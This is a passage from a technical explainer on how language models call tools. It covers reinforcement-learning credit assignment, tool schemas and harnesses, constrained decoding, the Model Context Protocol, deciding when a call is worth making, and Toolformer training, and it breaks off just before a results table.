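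Over enough tries the useful call stands out, because it occurs more often in successful attempts. But the gradient estimates are noisy when one reward covers many decisions. Suppose a network makes ten decisions like the calculator one, each worth exactly 0.9 or 0.6, and receives only the total at the end. The expected gradient for each call score is still 0.075. With a single decision and a baseline of 0.75, every estimate would be exactly right. With ten decisions and a baseline of 7.5, the other nine add noise with a standard deviation of 0.225, three times the signal. With 100 decisions the noise is about ten times the signal, and the number of tries needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions. Williams reported that REINFORCE was especially slow on tasks with several steps, because it spreads credit evenly across them.

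Zaremba and Sutskever reduced the noise in two ways, both crucial to their results. They credited each action only with the rewards that came after it, and they trained a second LSTM to predict the reward. The second LSTM read the whole input first so that it could set a lower baseline for a hard problem. Crediting actions only with later rewards doesn't help when a single reward arrives at the end, because all ten calls come before it.

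The effects of a mistake can also show up late. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, Dietz and Klakow (2021) trained a small network to close nested brackets with the help of a discrete memory. If the network removed an item from the wrong end of the memory, the mistake had no effect until the network needed that item many steps later.

Language models that make long chains of calls have the same problem. Developers often train them with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is right. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that a useful question, an error and its later repair all receive the same credit. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives a condition under which such training discourages tool calls overall. Across several attempts at one problem, the total credit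 for tool-call tokens is negative whenever the failed attempts contain more of them per turn than the successful ones. This could happen simply because a model keeps searching when it is stuck.

One remedy is to score each call separately. *TRACE* (2026) uses a second, fixed model to compute how probable the right answer is before and after each call, and bases the call's credit on the change. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method but computes the probability from the question and the retrieved documents, without the model's own reasoning and queries.

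*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) argues that this kind of scoring fails when a program checks only the final state of something like a database. In 98 percent of the attempts it measured, the progress signal changed on only one turn, when the model wrote its changes. Crediting that turn alone would ignore the reading calls that made the changes possible, so the paper defends giving every turn equal credit. The two approaches may suit different tasks, since a search can bring a model measurably closer to an answer, while a database shows no progress until something in it changes.

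### Starting from a pretrained network

A network with random weights would have almost no chance of learning to use a search engine this way. REINFORCE can only reward queries the network tries, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10²⁵ possible five-token queries, nearly all of them gibberish. A language model has already learned from ordinary text which words go together, so if it is asked about the weather in Oslo, it will probably write a usable query on the first attempt. Reinforcement learning then only has to choose among plausible queries.

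Dietz and Klakow tested how much the starting point matters. With random starting weights, their network kept settling on simple tricks that worked only for short strings. They then trained it briefly on records of correct action sequences and added noise to its weights until it couldn't reliably solve even short strings. From that start, REINFORCE taught the network to handle strings of length 10. The network recovered after a jump to 100 and was still improving at 1,000 when the experiment ended. Dietz and Klakow judged success by inspecting the network's actions and published no success rates, and the network had only a few thousand weights. Still, their result suggests that starting with even a rough approximation of the right actions can let REINFORCE succeed where it would otherwise fail.

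Researchers used the same approach for text before language models called tools. *Deep Reinforcement Learning For Sequence to Sequence Models* (2018), a survey, describes a proposal to train a network on correct outputs first and then switch gradually to REINFORCE. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) still treats REINFORCE as a foundational algorithm for language models, starting from a pretrained model.

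*Back to Basics* (2024) goes further and argues that pretraining makes the high variance of REINFORCE unimportant in practice, but its argument concerns models trained on human feedback to give single responses. For chains of tens or hundreds of tool calls, *TRACE* still describes outcome rewards as sparse and high in variance. Pretraining makes it much easier to find a sensible call, but it doesn't identify which of a hundred sensible calls led to the reward.

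It also does not ensure that the model calls often enough to learn from the results. If a model writes perfect calculator requests but makes them on only 1 percent of problems, its expected gradient is just 0.003, as in the earlier example. Developers can first train such a model on examples of good calls so that it makes more of them. *TRACE* reports large gains on long searches without this step, which suggests that its base model already searched often enough to learn from the rewards.

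## How does a language model call a tool today?

A language model calls a tool by writing the request as text, in a format that other software can detect. For example, OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 from December 2021, researched questions by writing commands for a text-only web browser, such as a search or a click on a link. A program carried out each command and returned the resulting page as text. In ReAct, a method from October 2022, the model alternates between written reasoning and commands in a single text. A model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls is called an agent, and Lambert says in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* that every modern agent still uses ReAct's pattern.

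In June 2023 OpenAI introduced function calling, which lets developers describe their own tools in a standard form instead of inventing a command language. According to Granados in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026), Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in 2024. The protocol standardises the connection to the programs that provide tools.

### The four parts of a tool

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, define a tool as a name, a description, a set of parameters and an executable function. The parameters are the values that a call has to supply. For the crate example, the first three parts could look like this:

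```json
{
  "name": "multiply",
  "description": "Multiply two whole numbers and return the exact product.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "a": {"type": "integer"},
      "b": {"type": "integer"}
    },
    "required": ["a", "b"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The "parameters" block is a schema, a formal description of the fields a call may contain and the type of value each takes. The fourth part, the executable function, is the program that does the multiplying. It can be one line of code on the same machine or a service run by another company.

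The model receives only the first three parts. In Hallinan and colleagues' notation, a model with a question *q* and *k* tools draws its output *s* from

s ~ P(s | q, (n₁, d₁, p₁), …, (nₖ, dₖ, pₖ))

where *n*, *d* and *p* are the name, description and parameters of each tool. If the output contains a call *c* to tool *i*, the harness runs that tool's function *e* on the arguments:

r = eᵢ(args)

The model then continues with the call and its result added to the input, where T stands for the whole set of tools:

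s′ ~ P(s′ | q, T, c, r)

The function itself never appears in the model's input. If the description above wrongly said "add", nothing in the input would show the mistake until a call returned an unexpected result.

Hallinan and colleagues built a set of tests around tools with poor or missing descriptions. In one test, a model plays chess by choosing among tools that each suggest a move. The tools have identical interfaces, but the chess engines behind them differ in strength, so the model can learn which is best only by using them. To address the problem, the researchers have a second model read records of past calls and rewrite the descriptions. They report that this method beat the baselines by 18.6 percent on average.

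### One call from start to finish

Before the model runs, the harness puts the description of the multiplication tool into the input, along with the question about 28 crates of 347 bolts. With OpenAI's models, the description goes into the system message, a block of instructions that normally comes first. OpenAI's *Function calling* states that the description therefore takes up context and that developers pay for it as input tokens.

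Suppose the model opens a tool call and continues:

```json
{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"a": 347, "b": 28}}
```

The model writes every part of this by predicting the next token, as it does with any other text. When it reaches the value of "a", it could write 374, just as the network with fifty digit nodes could.

Once the call is complete, the harness checks that a tool called "multiply" exists and that the arguments fit the schema. It can also refuse the call or ask the user first. It then runs the program, which returns 9716. The harness adds this number to the text with a label showing which call it came from, because a model can write several calls at once. Then it runs the network again on the tool description, the question, the call and the result. This time the model writes that there are 9,716 bolts. The output contains no call, so the harness shows it to the user and stops.

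The model is never connected to the calculator. Without a harness, it would write the same call and nothing would happen. If the harness inserted a wrong product, the model might well repeat it.

A search usually takes more than one cycle. Suppose a user asks how late the library in Millbrook, an invented town, is open this Saturday. The harness offers one tool that searches the web and one that opens a page. The model writes a search call with the query "Millbrook library opening hours". The harness sends the query to a search engine and inserts the titles and first lines of five pages into the model's context. One result gives the summer hours and mentions a notice about winter hours. The model could answer from the summer hours, but it writes a second call with the address of the notice. The harness downloads the notice and inserts its text, and the model answers that the library closes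 at four.

The harness does not check whether the notice is accurate or up to date. It also inserts any instructions the page contains, which creates a security problem that a later section covers.

By default, an OpenAI model may call tools any number of times or not at all. A developer can instead require a call, require a particular tool, or turn calls off. The harness may also be split between two companies, because OpenAI's servers run built-in tools such as web search, while the developer's software runs the developer's own functions.

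Besides passing messages back and forth, a harness chooses the instructions, shortens long results and selects what to drop when the context fills up. A published score for tool use therefore depends on both the model and the harness. Lambert cites an NVIDIA experiment in which one model, before any further training, scored 3.8 percent on a set of real software bugs with the Codex harness and 34.6 percent with Qwen Code. The model was unfamiliar with Codex, and training with it raised the Codex score to 26.4 percent.

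### Special tokens and chat templates

The harness has to distinguish a tool call from an answer that only mentions one, so many developers add special tokens to the model's token list. These include a marker that opens each message, one that opens a tool call and one that ends the model's turn. The software that splits text into tokens can reserve these special tokens, so that a user who types the same characters gets ordinary tokens instead.

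A chat template is a small program that joins the instructions, tool descriptions, messages and results into one sequence, with the markers in the right places. The format varies between models. Some write their calls as JSON, the notation shown above, and others write something closer to a line of Python. Developers rarely have to deal with these differences, because the template handles them. But the template has to match the format the model learned in training, or the model may write calls that the harness can't read.

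The markers show which text came from the user and which came from a tool, but they don't force the model to treat the two differently, because the network processes all of the text with the same weights.

### Constrained decoding

A model can still leave out a bracket or invent a parameter. Constrained decoding prevents this by changing how the software picks tokens. At each step, a program works out which tokens could still lead to output that fits the schema. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

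p′(t) = p(t) · m(t) / Σᵤ p(u) · m(u)

Here p(t) is the model's probability for token *t*, and m(t) is 1 if the token is allowed and 0 if it isn't. If nothing cuts the output short, the finished call fits the schema. OpenAI offers this as "strict mode" and recommends that developers always switch it on.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the format of a call. Suppose a weather tool accepts "celsius" or "fahrenheit" and the user asks for kelvin. If each word is one token, the model might give "kelvin" a probability of 0.6, "celsius" 0.3 and "fahrenheit" 0.1. Constrained decoding removes "kelvin" and rescales the other two to 0.75 and 0.25, so the call will be valid but contain the wrong unit. The multiplication call with 374 would also pass, since 374 is a valid integer.

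Strict mode can cause a model to make up a value. It requires every parameter, so once the model has started a weather call, it has to write some location even if the user didn't give one. Developers can avoid this by allowing an empty value.

A well-designed schema can rule out some senseless calls. OpenAI's example is a tool for controlling a light with separate "on" and "off" parameters, which permits a call that sets both to true. A single parameter with two possible values prevents this. OpenAI also advises against asking the model for values the program already has, such as the number of the order a customer has just selected.

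Other conventions are hard to express in a schema. If a parameter for a due date accepts any text, "Nov 6, 2024" and "2024-11-06" are both valid, but the program may be able to read only one. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) reports that adding sample calls to tool descriptions raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72 to 90 percent in internal tests.

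### The Model Context Protocol

Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred services could require a thousand separate connectors, one for each pair. A common standard reduces this to 110 implementations, one for each application and each service.

The Model Context Protocol divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on another company's computers. The host creates one client for each server to handle messages with that server. The host and its clients are part of the harness, and the servers are on the tool side.

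A client sends a request called "tools/list", and the server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool. The host combines the lists from all its servers and gives the descriptions to the model. When the model writes a call, the host finds the server that offers the tool, and the client sends that server a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and arguments. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client calls a weather tool with the location "New York" and gets back a short text with the temperature (72°F) and conditions (partly cloudy). The host puts that text into the model's input. The model does not need to use the protocol itself, so a developer can switch to another company's model and keep the same servers.

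If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the host should add something to the names to tell them apart. If a call fails because of its arguments, the server should return an explanation that the model can use. For example, a booking tool might report that the departure date must be in the future and include today's date, so that the model can correct its call and try again.

The latest version came out on 28 July 2026. Until then, a client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version, and the server could then keep track of the client through a session number. That was awkward for large services, which run many copies of the same server. Either every later request had to reach the copy that held the session, or all the copies had to share storage. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) team announced, the new version drops the handshake and the session, and any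 copy can now handle any request. The main changes, which Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists in full, are:

| | Before July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a connection | handshake, then optionally a session number | no handshake; every request carries its protocol version and the client's capabilities |
| Information kept between calls | the server could tie it to the session | the server returns an identifier, and the model includes it in later calls |
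| Question to the user during a call | the server sent it over a connection that stayed open | the server returns "input required", and the client repeats the call with the answer |
| List of tools | could differ between connections | the same for every connection, apart from differences in permissions, with a time limit for reuse |

The second change requires the model to copy identifiers from one call to the next. To fill a shopping basket, for example, the model first calls a tool that creates the basket and returns an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3". It then includes that identifier in every call that adds an item. The protocol's developers say they found this works better than hidden session information, because the model can see the identifier and pass it from one tool to another, but they give no measurements. The model can also miscopy the identifier, just as Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes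 miscopied the sums it had computed.

The protocol's developers report nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million. The protocol is clearly in wide use, but automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so the figures don't measure how many applications use it or how often models call the tools.

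### Searching for tools

When servers are easy to connect, a model can end up with many tool descriptions in its input. In an example from Anthropic, the descriptions of 58 tools from five servers use about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The company has seen descriptions use 134,000 tokens in its own systems. A long list also makes it harder for the model to pick the right tool, especially when tools have similar names, such as "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

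Tool search keeps most tool descriptions out of the input. The model starts with one tool for searching the catalogue and perhaps a few others that it uses often. If it needs to do something on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it searches for "github". The harness then adds the full descriptions of the matching tools to the input, and the model can call them.

OpenAI's *Tool search* adds the new descriptions at the end of the context to reduce costs. Providers can store the calculations for the beginning of an input and reuse them on the next run, but only up to the first changed token. Inserting a description near the start would force them to recompute nearly the whole input.

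The extra search takes time, so it isn't worthwhile for a handful of tools. It can also miss the right tool. Anthropic's search matches names and descriptions, so a tool described only as "Execute order query" may not turn up when the model looks for a customer's purchases.

### Calls made from code

In an ordinary chain of calls, the model reads every result. In an example from Anthropic, a user asks which members of a 20-person team overspent their travel budget. The model has to request each person's expenses, which come to more than 2,000 lines. It then has to add them up itself, though language models do long sums badly without a tool.

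Alternatively, the model can write a short program that makes the calls. The harness runs the program in an isolated environment and pauses it whenever it needs a result from a tool. The result goes to the program, not into the model's context. The program adds up the expenses, compares them with the budgets and prints the two or three names the model needs. A program that makes 20 calls avoids at least 19 runs of the model.

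Anthropic measured both methods in internal tests and published these results in November 2025:

| Method | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool search | tokens used before work begins, with over 50 tools | about 77,000 | about 8,700 |
| Tool search | accuracy of Claude Opus 4 with many tools | 49% | 74% |
| Tool search | accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 with many tools | 79.5% | 88.1% |
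| Calls from code | average tokens on complex research tasks | 43,588 | 27,297 |
| Calls from code | accuracy at finding internal information | 25.6% | 28.5% |

Anthropic puts the first saving at 85 percent, although its own figures give 89 percent. That saving is mostly arithmetic and should hold for any model with a similar catalogue. The accuracy gains are less certain to carry over, because Opus 4.5 gained much less from tool search than the older Opus 4, and the models of 2026 may gain less still. Calling tools from code saved 37 percent of the tokens but improved accuracy by only about three percentage points in the test shown.

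The saving comes from hiding intermediate results from the model, but this also prevents the model from detecting problems in them. If one expense is in yen and the rest are in dollars, a program that doesn't check currencies will add them together, but a model reading the lines might detect the mismatch. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends code for predictable steps that reduce a lot of data to a little, and direct calls when each result should influence the next decision. OpenAI also recommends direct calls by default for anything that writes data or needs approval. It publishes no savings figures and tells developers to measure the effect on their own tasks.

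### Memory as a tool

A language model can also use tools to store and retrieve text. One kind of memory is a collection of documents that the model can search, such as a company's manuals. One of OpenAI's built-in tools searches the developer's own files. In a common design, software cuts the documents into passages and uses a neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then turns the model's query into a list in the same way and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's.

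Document search resembles the Neural Turing Machine's content lookup and often uses the same cosine similarity, but it returns a few whole passages instead of a blend of everything in memory. If the right passage ranks eleventh and the search returns ten, the model doesn't see it.

The other kind is notes the model writes for later use. While repairing a program, it might use an acting call to save a file saying that 14 tests pass and the fifteenth fails because of a date format. The next day, in a new conversation, it can retrieve the file with a reading call. Its weights haven't changed in between, so it carries over only what it wrote in the note. The model also has to know that the file exists, so the harness usually mentions it in the instructions. Gradients can't pass through a text file as they do through the Neural Turing Machine's memory, so training a model to write useful notes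 takes examples or rewards.

| | Context window | Searchable documents | The model's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | instructions, conversation and recent tool results | text that people or programs have added | whatever the model chose to save |
| How the model gets at it | attention, at every token | a search call | a call that opens the file |
| How long it lasts | until the conversation ends or the harness removes it | until somebody deletes it | until somebody deletes it |
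| Typical failure | the model overlooks details as the window fills | the search misses the right passage | the note is incomplete or out of date |

A model can use text in its context window without having to search for it. If a customer's allergy is mentioned in the conversation, the model can use that information, but if the allergy is recorded only in stored text, the model may not search for it. Stored text, however, takes up no context until the model retrieves it, and it can be far longer than any context window.

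Long tasks often need both, because harnesses remove things from the context. OpenAI lets developers set the token count at which the system compacts the context, replacing earlier text with something shorter. Many systems also delete the model's written reasoning once it has answered the user, according to Lambert, though some models, such as Kimi K3, keep it. A conclusion that appears only in the reasoning may therefore be gone by the user's next message. Similarly, if compaction drops an identifier like "bsk_a1b2c3" and the model has no note of it, the model can't add anything to that shopping basket, even though the basket still exists on the server.

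## When is a call worth making?

A harness will run almost any valid call, useful or not, so the model needs a standard for when to make one. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose judging a call by whether the model needs help, whether the tool would improve the result, and whether the improvement is worth the resources the call uses.

### Need, utility and affordability

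Wu and colleagues compare two runs of one model on the same task *x*. In one run the model has no tool, and in the other it has to use the tool. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. The model needs help if its score without the tool is below some threshold of acceptable quality. The utility of the call is the difference between the two scores:

Δ(x) = s_tool(x) − s_alone(x)

A call has zero utility if it makes no difference and negative utility if it does harm, for instance when a misleading web page leads the model to abandon a correct answer.

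Affordability compares the gain with the cost in money, time and tokens. If each call has a price on the same scale as the score, a call is worth making when its gain exceeds the price. If the model may instead make at most K calls across many tasks, the best plan is to spend them on the K tasks with the largest positive gains. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Task | Score alone | Score with a tool | Gain |
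|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two six-digit numbers | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Find a small library's opening hours | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Explain a software fault that nobody has written about | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Name the capital of France | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.02 |

If the model can make only two calls, it should use them for the multiplication and the library's opening hours, for a total gain of 1.25. If it chose the two tasks it does worst on without a call, it would search for the software fault instead of the opening hours, and the total gain would be 0.90.

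Wu and colleagues point out that the gain can't exceed 1 − s_alone, so a model that already scores 0.95 can gain at most 0.05 from any tool. They also note that need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on the tool. Switching to a better search engine raises the utility of a search but doesn't change the need for help. Estimating utility therefore requires predicting both what the tool will return and how well the model will use it.

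They also say that tool use should begin with need. Taken strictly, that would rule out some good calls. If the threshold is 0.6, a model that scores 0.7 alone doesn't need a tool, yet a call that raises its score to 0.95 is worth making even with a penalty of 0.1 for calling. Need is more useful as a quick first filter than as a condition for every call.

### Adding price and risk

A fuller rule subtracts both the price of the call and the harm it might do:

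net value = gain − price − (chance of harm × size of harm)

Suppose, again only for illustration, that a model succeeds with probability 0.6 alone and 0.9 with a tool, and that each call carries a penalty of 0.1. The net value of calling is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the model should call. If the model succeeds with probability 0.95 alone and 0.9 with the tool, the net value is −0.05 − 0.1 = −0.15, and the model should not call even if the penalty is zero.

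Now suppose the first call also has a 1 percent chance of causing a loss of 50, where a successful task is worth 1. For example, it might delete files worth as much as fifty such tasks. The expected loss is 0.5, which lowers the net value to −0.3. The call would break even at a 0.4 percent chance of harm, or one in 250. It is hard to verify from experience that the risk is that low, because even at a 1 percent risk, 100 calls in a row have a 37 percent chance of doing no harm.

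The harm needs its own term because a score between 0 and 1 can't express it. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, the lowest possible utility is −1, for a model that would have answered perfectly without the call but fails completely with it. That scale is adequate for most reading calls, but acting calls can do far more damage than a failed task, as a later section describes.

### The problem of hindsight

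A model has to decide whether to make a call before either score is available, so it can't apply the utility formula directly. Wu and colleagues describe calling whenever utility is positive as an upper bound that no one could deploy, because it uses both results.

The bound can be well above what any real policy could reach. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of a set of questions correctly alone and 90 percent with a search, the two results are independent, and nothing about a question shows whether the model will get it wrong. The best real policy is to search every time, which scores 90 percent. A policy with hindsight would search only for the 36 percent of questions that the model gets wrong alone and right with a search, and it would score 96 percent.

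This affects how to count mistakes. Overcalling means calling a tool when the call brings no gain, and undercalling means not calling one when it would. In hindsight, the 64 percent of searches that bring no gain in this example are all overcalls. Yet if each search carries a penalty of 0.1, searching every time is the right policy, because a search gains 0.3 on average. Some of the gap that Wu and colleagues found between real models and the hindsight policy must therefore be unavoidable.

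A usable rule therefore has to work with the expected gain, given only what the model has to go on before the call.

### The value of information

Decision theory already had such a rule. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints a 1966 paper in which Howard works out what information is worth to a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. If the company bids less than its rivals, it earns its bid minus its cost; otherwise it earns nothing. Its best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96, or about 0.28.

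Howard then imagines a clairvoyant who offers to reveal one of the unknown numbers before the company bids. The value of the information is the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it. This value is 27/96 for the rival's bid but only 1/96 for the company's own cost, because knowing the rival's bid lets the company control whether it wins. Since the clairvoyant is never wrong, these values are the most the company should pay for a real study of either number.

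For a tool call *q* that could return various replies *y*, the general formula is:

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y) · max_a E[U(a) | y] − max_a E[U(a)]

Here *a* is the final answer or action, U(a) is how good it turns out to be, and E is the expected value. The first term is the average value of the best choice after each possible reply. The second is the value of the best choice the model could make now. The formula uses only probabilities that the model could have before the call.

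Information has value only if it could change what the model does. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a library closes at four and a 30 percent chance that it closes at six. Without a search, it should answer "four" and will be right with probability 0.7. A page that is always right would raise this to 1, so looking at it is worth 0.3. A page that is right 80 percent of the time is worth 0.1. One that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing, because "four" would remain the better answer even if the page gave six.

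Leaving aside the resources a call uses, the value of information can't be negative, because an ideal reasoner can always ignore a bad reply. Real models don't always ignore bad replies, so the utility that Wu and colleagues measure can be negative. For example, a model that always copied the 60 percent page would be right less often than if it had not looked.

The formula needs accurate probabilities. If a model assigns a 95 percent probability to answers that are right only 60 percent of the time, the estimated value of a search will be 0.05 or less. If the search would raise the success rate to 90 percent, skipping it forgoes a gain of 0.3. Overconfidence therefore leads to too few calls, and underconfidence to too many. The hindsight objection rules out an ideal policy that anyone could deploy, but it leaves the practical problem of estimating these probabilities. Wu and colleagues made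 some progress on predicting need. Small classifiers that took a model's internal values as input usually predicted it better than the model's own statements did, though similar classifiers for utility helped little.

### The value of a further computation

A calculator saves the model from computing an answer itself. It doesn't provide information in quite this sense, because the product of 347 and 28 already follows from the question. In the late 1980s Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how to value a computation, using game programs that have to decide how long to examine a position before they move.

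Russell (2013), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, gives the expected benefit of examining a move other than the current favourite:

E[Δ] = ∫ p(x) · (x − α) dx, for all x above α

Here α is the estimated value of the favourite, *x* is the other move's value after the examination, and p(x) is the probability density of *x*. Values below α don't count, because the program would play the favourite anyway. Suppose the favourite is worth 0.6, and examining another move has a 30 percent chance of showing that the move is worth 0.9 and a 70 percent chance of showing that it is worth less than 0.6. The expected benefit is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09, so the examination is worthwhile at a cost of 0.05 but not at 0.1.

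Russell's program keeps choosing the computation whose benefit most outweighs the time it takes, and makes its move once no computation is worth the time. In Othello, it beat a standard search program by six games to two while examining about one sixtieth as many positions, though eight games are too few to show that it played better. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarises Russell and Wefald's two reasons to stop thinking: the time outweighs the expected gain, or further computation can't make a difference.

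A language model can also do more computation by writing out the steps of a multiplication, so the alternative to calling a calculator is often more reasoning rather than an immediate answer. Because Wu and colleagues limited output to 512 tokens, their models may have needed the calculator more than they would have with a higher limit.

Deciding whether to compute also takes computation. Russell concedes that his full formula is hard to evaluate during a game, and uses approximations. When a call is harmless and uses few resources, estimating its value can take more resources than making it. A fixed rule, such as using the calculator for every product of two multi-digit numbers, may then work better than carefully weighing each call.

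### Checks, delayed gains and private data

The simple rule gives a model little reason to check something it is sure of. If it is 98 percent sure of a drug dose, a lookup can raise its chance of being right by at most 0.02. But if a wrong dose counts as a loss of 20 and the lookup would catch every mistake, the lookup is worth 0.02 × 20 = 0.4. The lookup also gives the user a source to check, which a score for correctness doesn't measure. Developers who keep records of these lookups can also learn how often the model is wrong when it is sure. A lookup can improve the answer itself only if the model would change its answer when the source disagrees.

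Some calls are valuable only because they lead to a later call. In the earlier library example, the search result gave only the summer hours but led to a notice with the winter hours. Suppose each call carries a penalty of 0.05, the search alone would not improve the answer, and opening the notice raises the chance of a right answer by 0.3. The two calls together have a net value of 0.2. A model that evaluates one call at a time would value the search at −0.05 and skip it, so it would never open the notice. The effect is smaller in the bidding example that Howard and Matheson reprint, where learning both unknown numbers is worth 29/96 and the values of learning each one alone add up to 28/96.

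A model can avoid this mistake by evaluating whole plans, but the number of plans grows quickly. With ten possible calls at every step, there are 100,000 sequences of five calls, even before counting the different replies each call might get.

A call can also reveal private data, and how much it reveals depends on the wording of the query. Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe with her antidepressant, and her name and employer appear earlier in the conversation. A search for the two drug names would bring nearly all the benefit. Adding her name and employer would reveal information about her health to the search company and probably would not improve the results. The model should therefore compare possible queries as well as decide whether to search. Sometimes no wording is safe, for example when a company is secretly planning to buy a competitor and the competitor's name alone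 would reveal the plan. The harm falls on the user, who often does not see the query, so it is easy to leave out of a calculation based on scores and prices.

### Asking the user, or declining

Besides calling a tool or answering from memory, a model can ask a follow-up question or admit that its tools can't answer. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a set of tests that a later section covers, includes these options. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "book a flight to London", which leaves out the budget, the departure time and whether a stopover is acceptable. A search of available flights would not reveal the user's preferences.

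The same arithmetic can compare all four options. Suppose a user asks when the library in Millbrook closes, and there are two towns with that name. The model thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user means the nearer one. A right answer scores 1, and a wrong one scores −1 because the user makes a wasted trip. Searching takes 0.05 off the score and finds the right hours 90 percent of the time if the search is for the right town. Asking the user a question takes 0.1 off. The model would be right 30 percent of the time if it answered from memory.

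| Option | Calculation | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 0.30 − 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Search for the nearer town and answer | 0.54 − 0.46 − 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Ask which town, then search and answer | 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Decline to answer | | 0 |

The best choice is to ask and then search, since neither step is much use alone. If the user can't reply and a wasted trip counts as a loss of 2, the value of searching for the nearer town falls to −0.43, and the model should say that it can't tell which library the user means.

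Dong and colleagues turned this reasoning into a procedure. A language model lists possible user intentions with probabilities, proposes some multiple-choice or yes-no questions, and predicts the answers to each. It then estimates how much better its final choice would be after each answer and subtracts a fixed penalty per question. If the best question still has a positive value, the model asks it, and otherwise it acts. Because the procedure plans only one question ahead, it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

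The main alternative, asking whenever the model's confidence is below a fixed threshold, ignores what is at stake. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. If a model is 90 percent sure in both cases, a question that would remove all doubt is worth 0.1 points for the animal and 1 point for the diagnosis. If asking deducts 0.2 points, the model should ask only about the diagnosis, and no single threshold can produce that result. Dong and colleagues report that their procedure did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers set the value of success and the penalty for asking in those tests, whereas a model in ordinary use has to guess both.

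The value of asking first also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. One of the prompts in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tells the model that the user will correct an off-topic answer, so it can answer sooner and revise. In the library example, the model could search for the nearer town and name it in its answer. Suppose a correction subtracts 0.15 from the value of the result and a second search subtracts 0.05. The model picks the wrong town 40 percent of the time, so the average loss is 0.08, slightly less than the 0.1 lost by asking. This works only if the user notices the wrong town before setting out. It doesn't work for an acting call that can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person.

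## How is a language model trained to decide when to call?

At each point in its output, a language model assigns a probability to the token that opens a tool call, without first calculating the value of the information the call would return. Training adjusts how this probability depends on the preceding text, so that ideally it is high where a call would help and low elsewhere. This requires evidence about which calls helped, and the methods below differ mainly in where that evidence comes from.

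### Toolformer: calls that make text easier to predict

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) made its training examples from ordinary web pages. It used GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. Guided by a few written examples for each tool, GPT-J picked places in the pages where a call might be useful and wrote the calls. A program ran every call, and a filter kept only those whose results made the next few words easier for GPT-J to predict.

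For a call at position *i*, the filter uses a weighted loss over the tokens that follow:

L(z) = −Σⱼ v(j − i) · log p(xⱼ | z, x₁ … xⱼ₋₁)

Here xⱼ is a token of the original page, and z is extra text that the program puts in front of the page. The factors v fall steadily from 1/3 for the first token after the call to zero for the sixth, so a call has to come shortly before the words it helps with. The filter keeps the call if

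min(L(nothing), L(call without result)) − L(call with result) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold. The comparison with a bare call is needed because the wording of a query can itself hint at the next words, and the filter should credit only the result.

Schick and colleagues give the example "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with a call before "29" that divides 400 by 1400. Suppose GPT-J gives "29" a probability of 0.05 with no call, 0.08 with the call alone, and 0.90 with the call and its result, 0.29. If the other tokens are unaffected, "29" contributes 0.84 to the loss with the call alone and 0.04 with the result. The difference is 0.81, so the call passes a threshold of 0.5 but not a threshold of 1. If three other tokens came between the call and the number, the difference would be only 0.32 and the call would fail both thresholds.

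The filter's choices were mostly sensible. A question about the length of the Nile, placed just before the answer, scored 2.08. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", a call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02. But a search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92 even though it returned an unhelpful passage about a pop song.

Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the same pages, with the calls that passed the filter and their results inserted. The filter's score is similar to the utility of a call described in the previous section, but it uses text prediction instead of a task score. The score depends on the text that follows a call, which is acceptable because the trained model has to reproduce the decision from the preceding text alone.

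The table gives accuracy, in percent, on three sets of arithmetic word problems.

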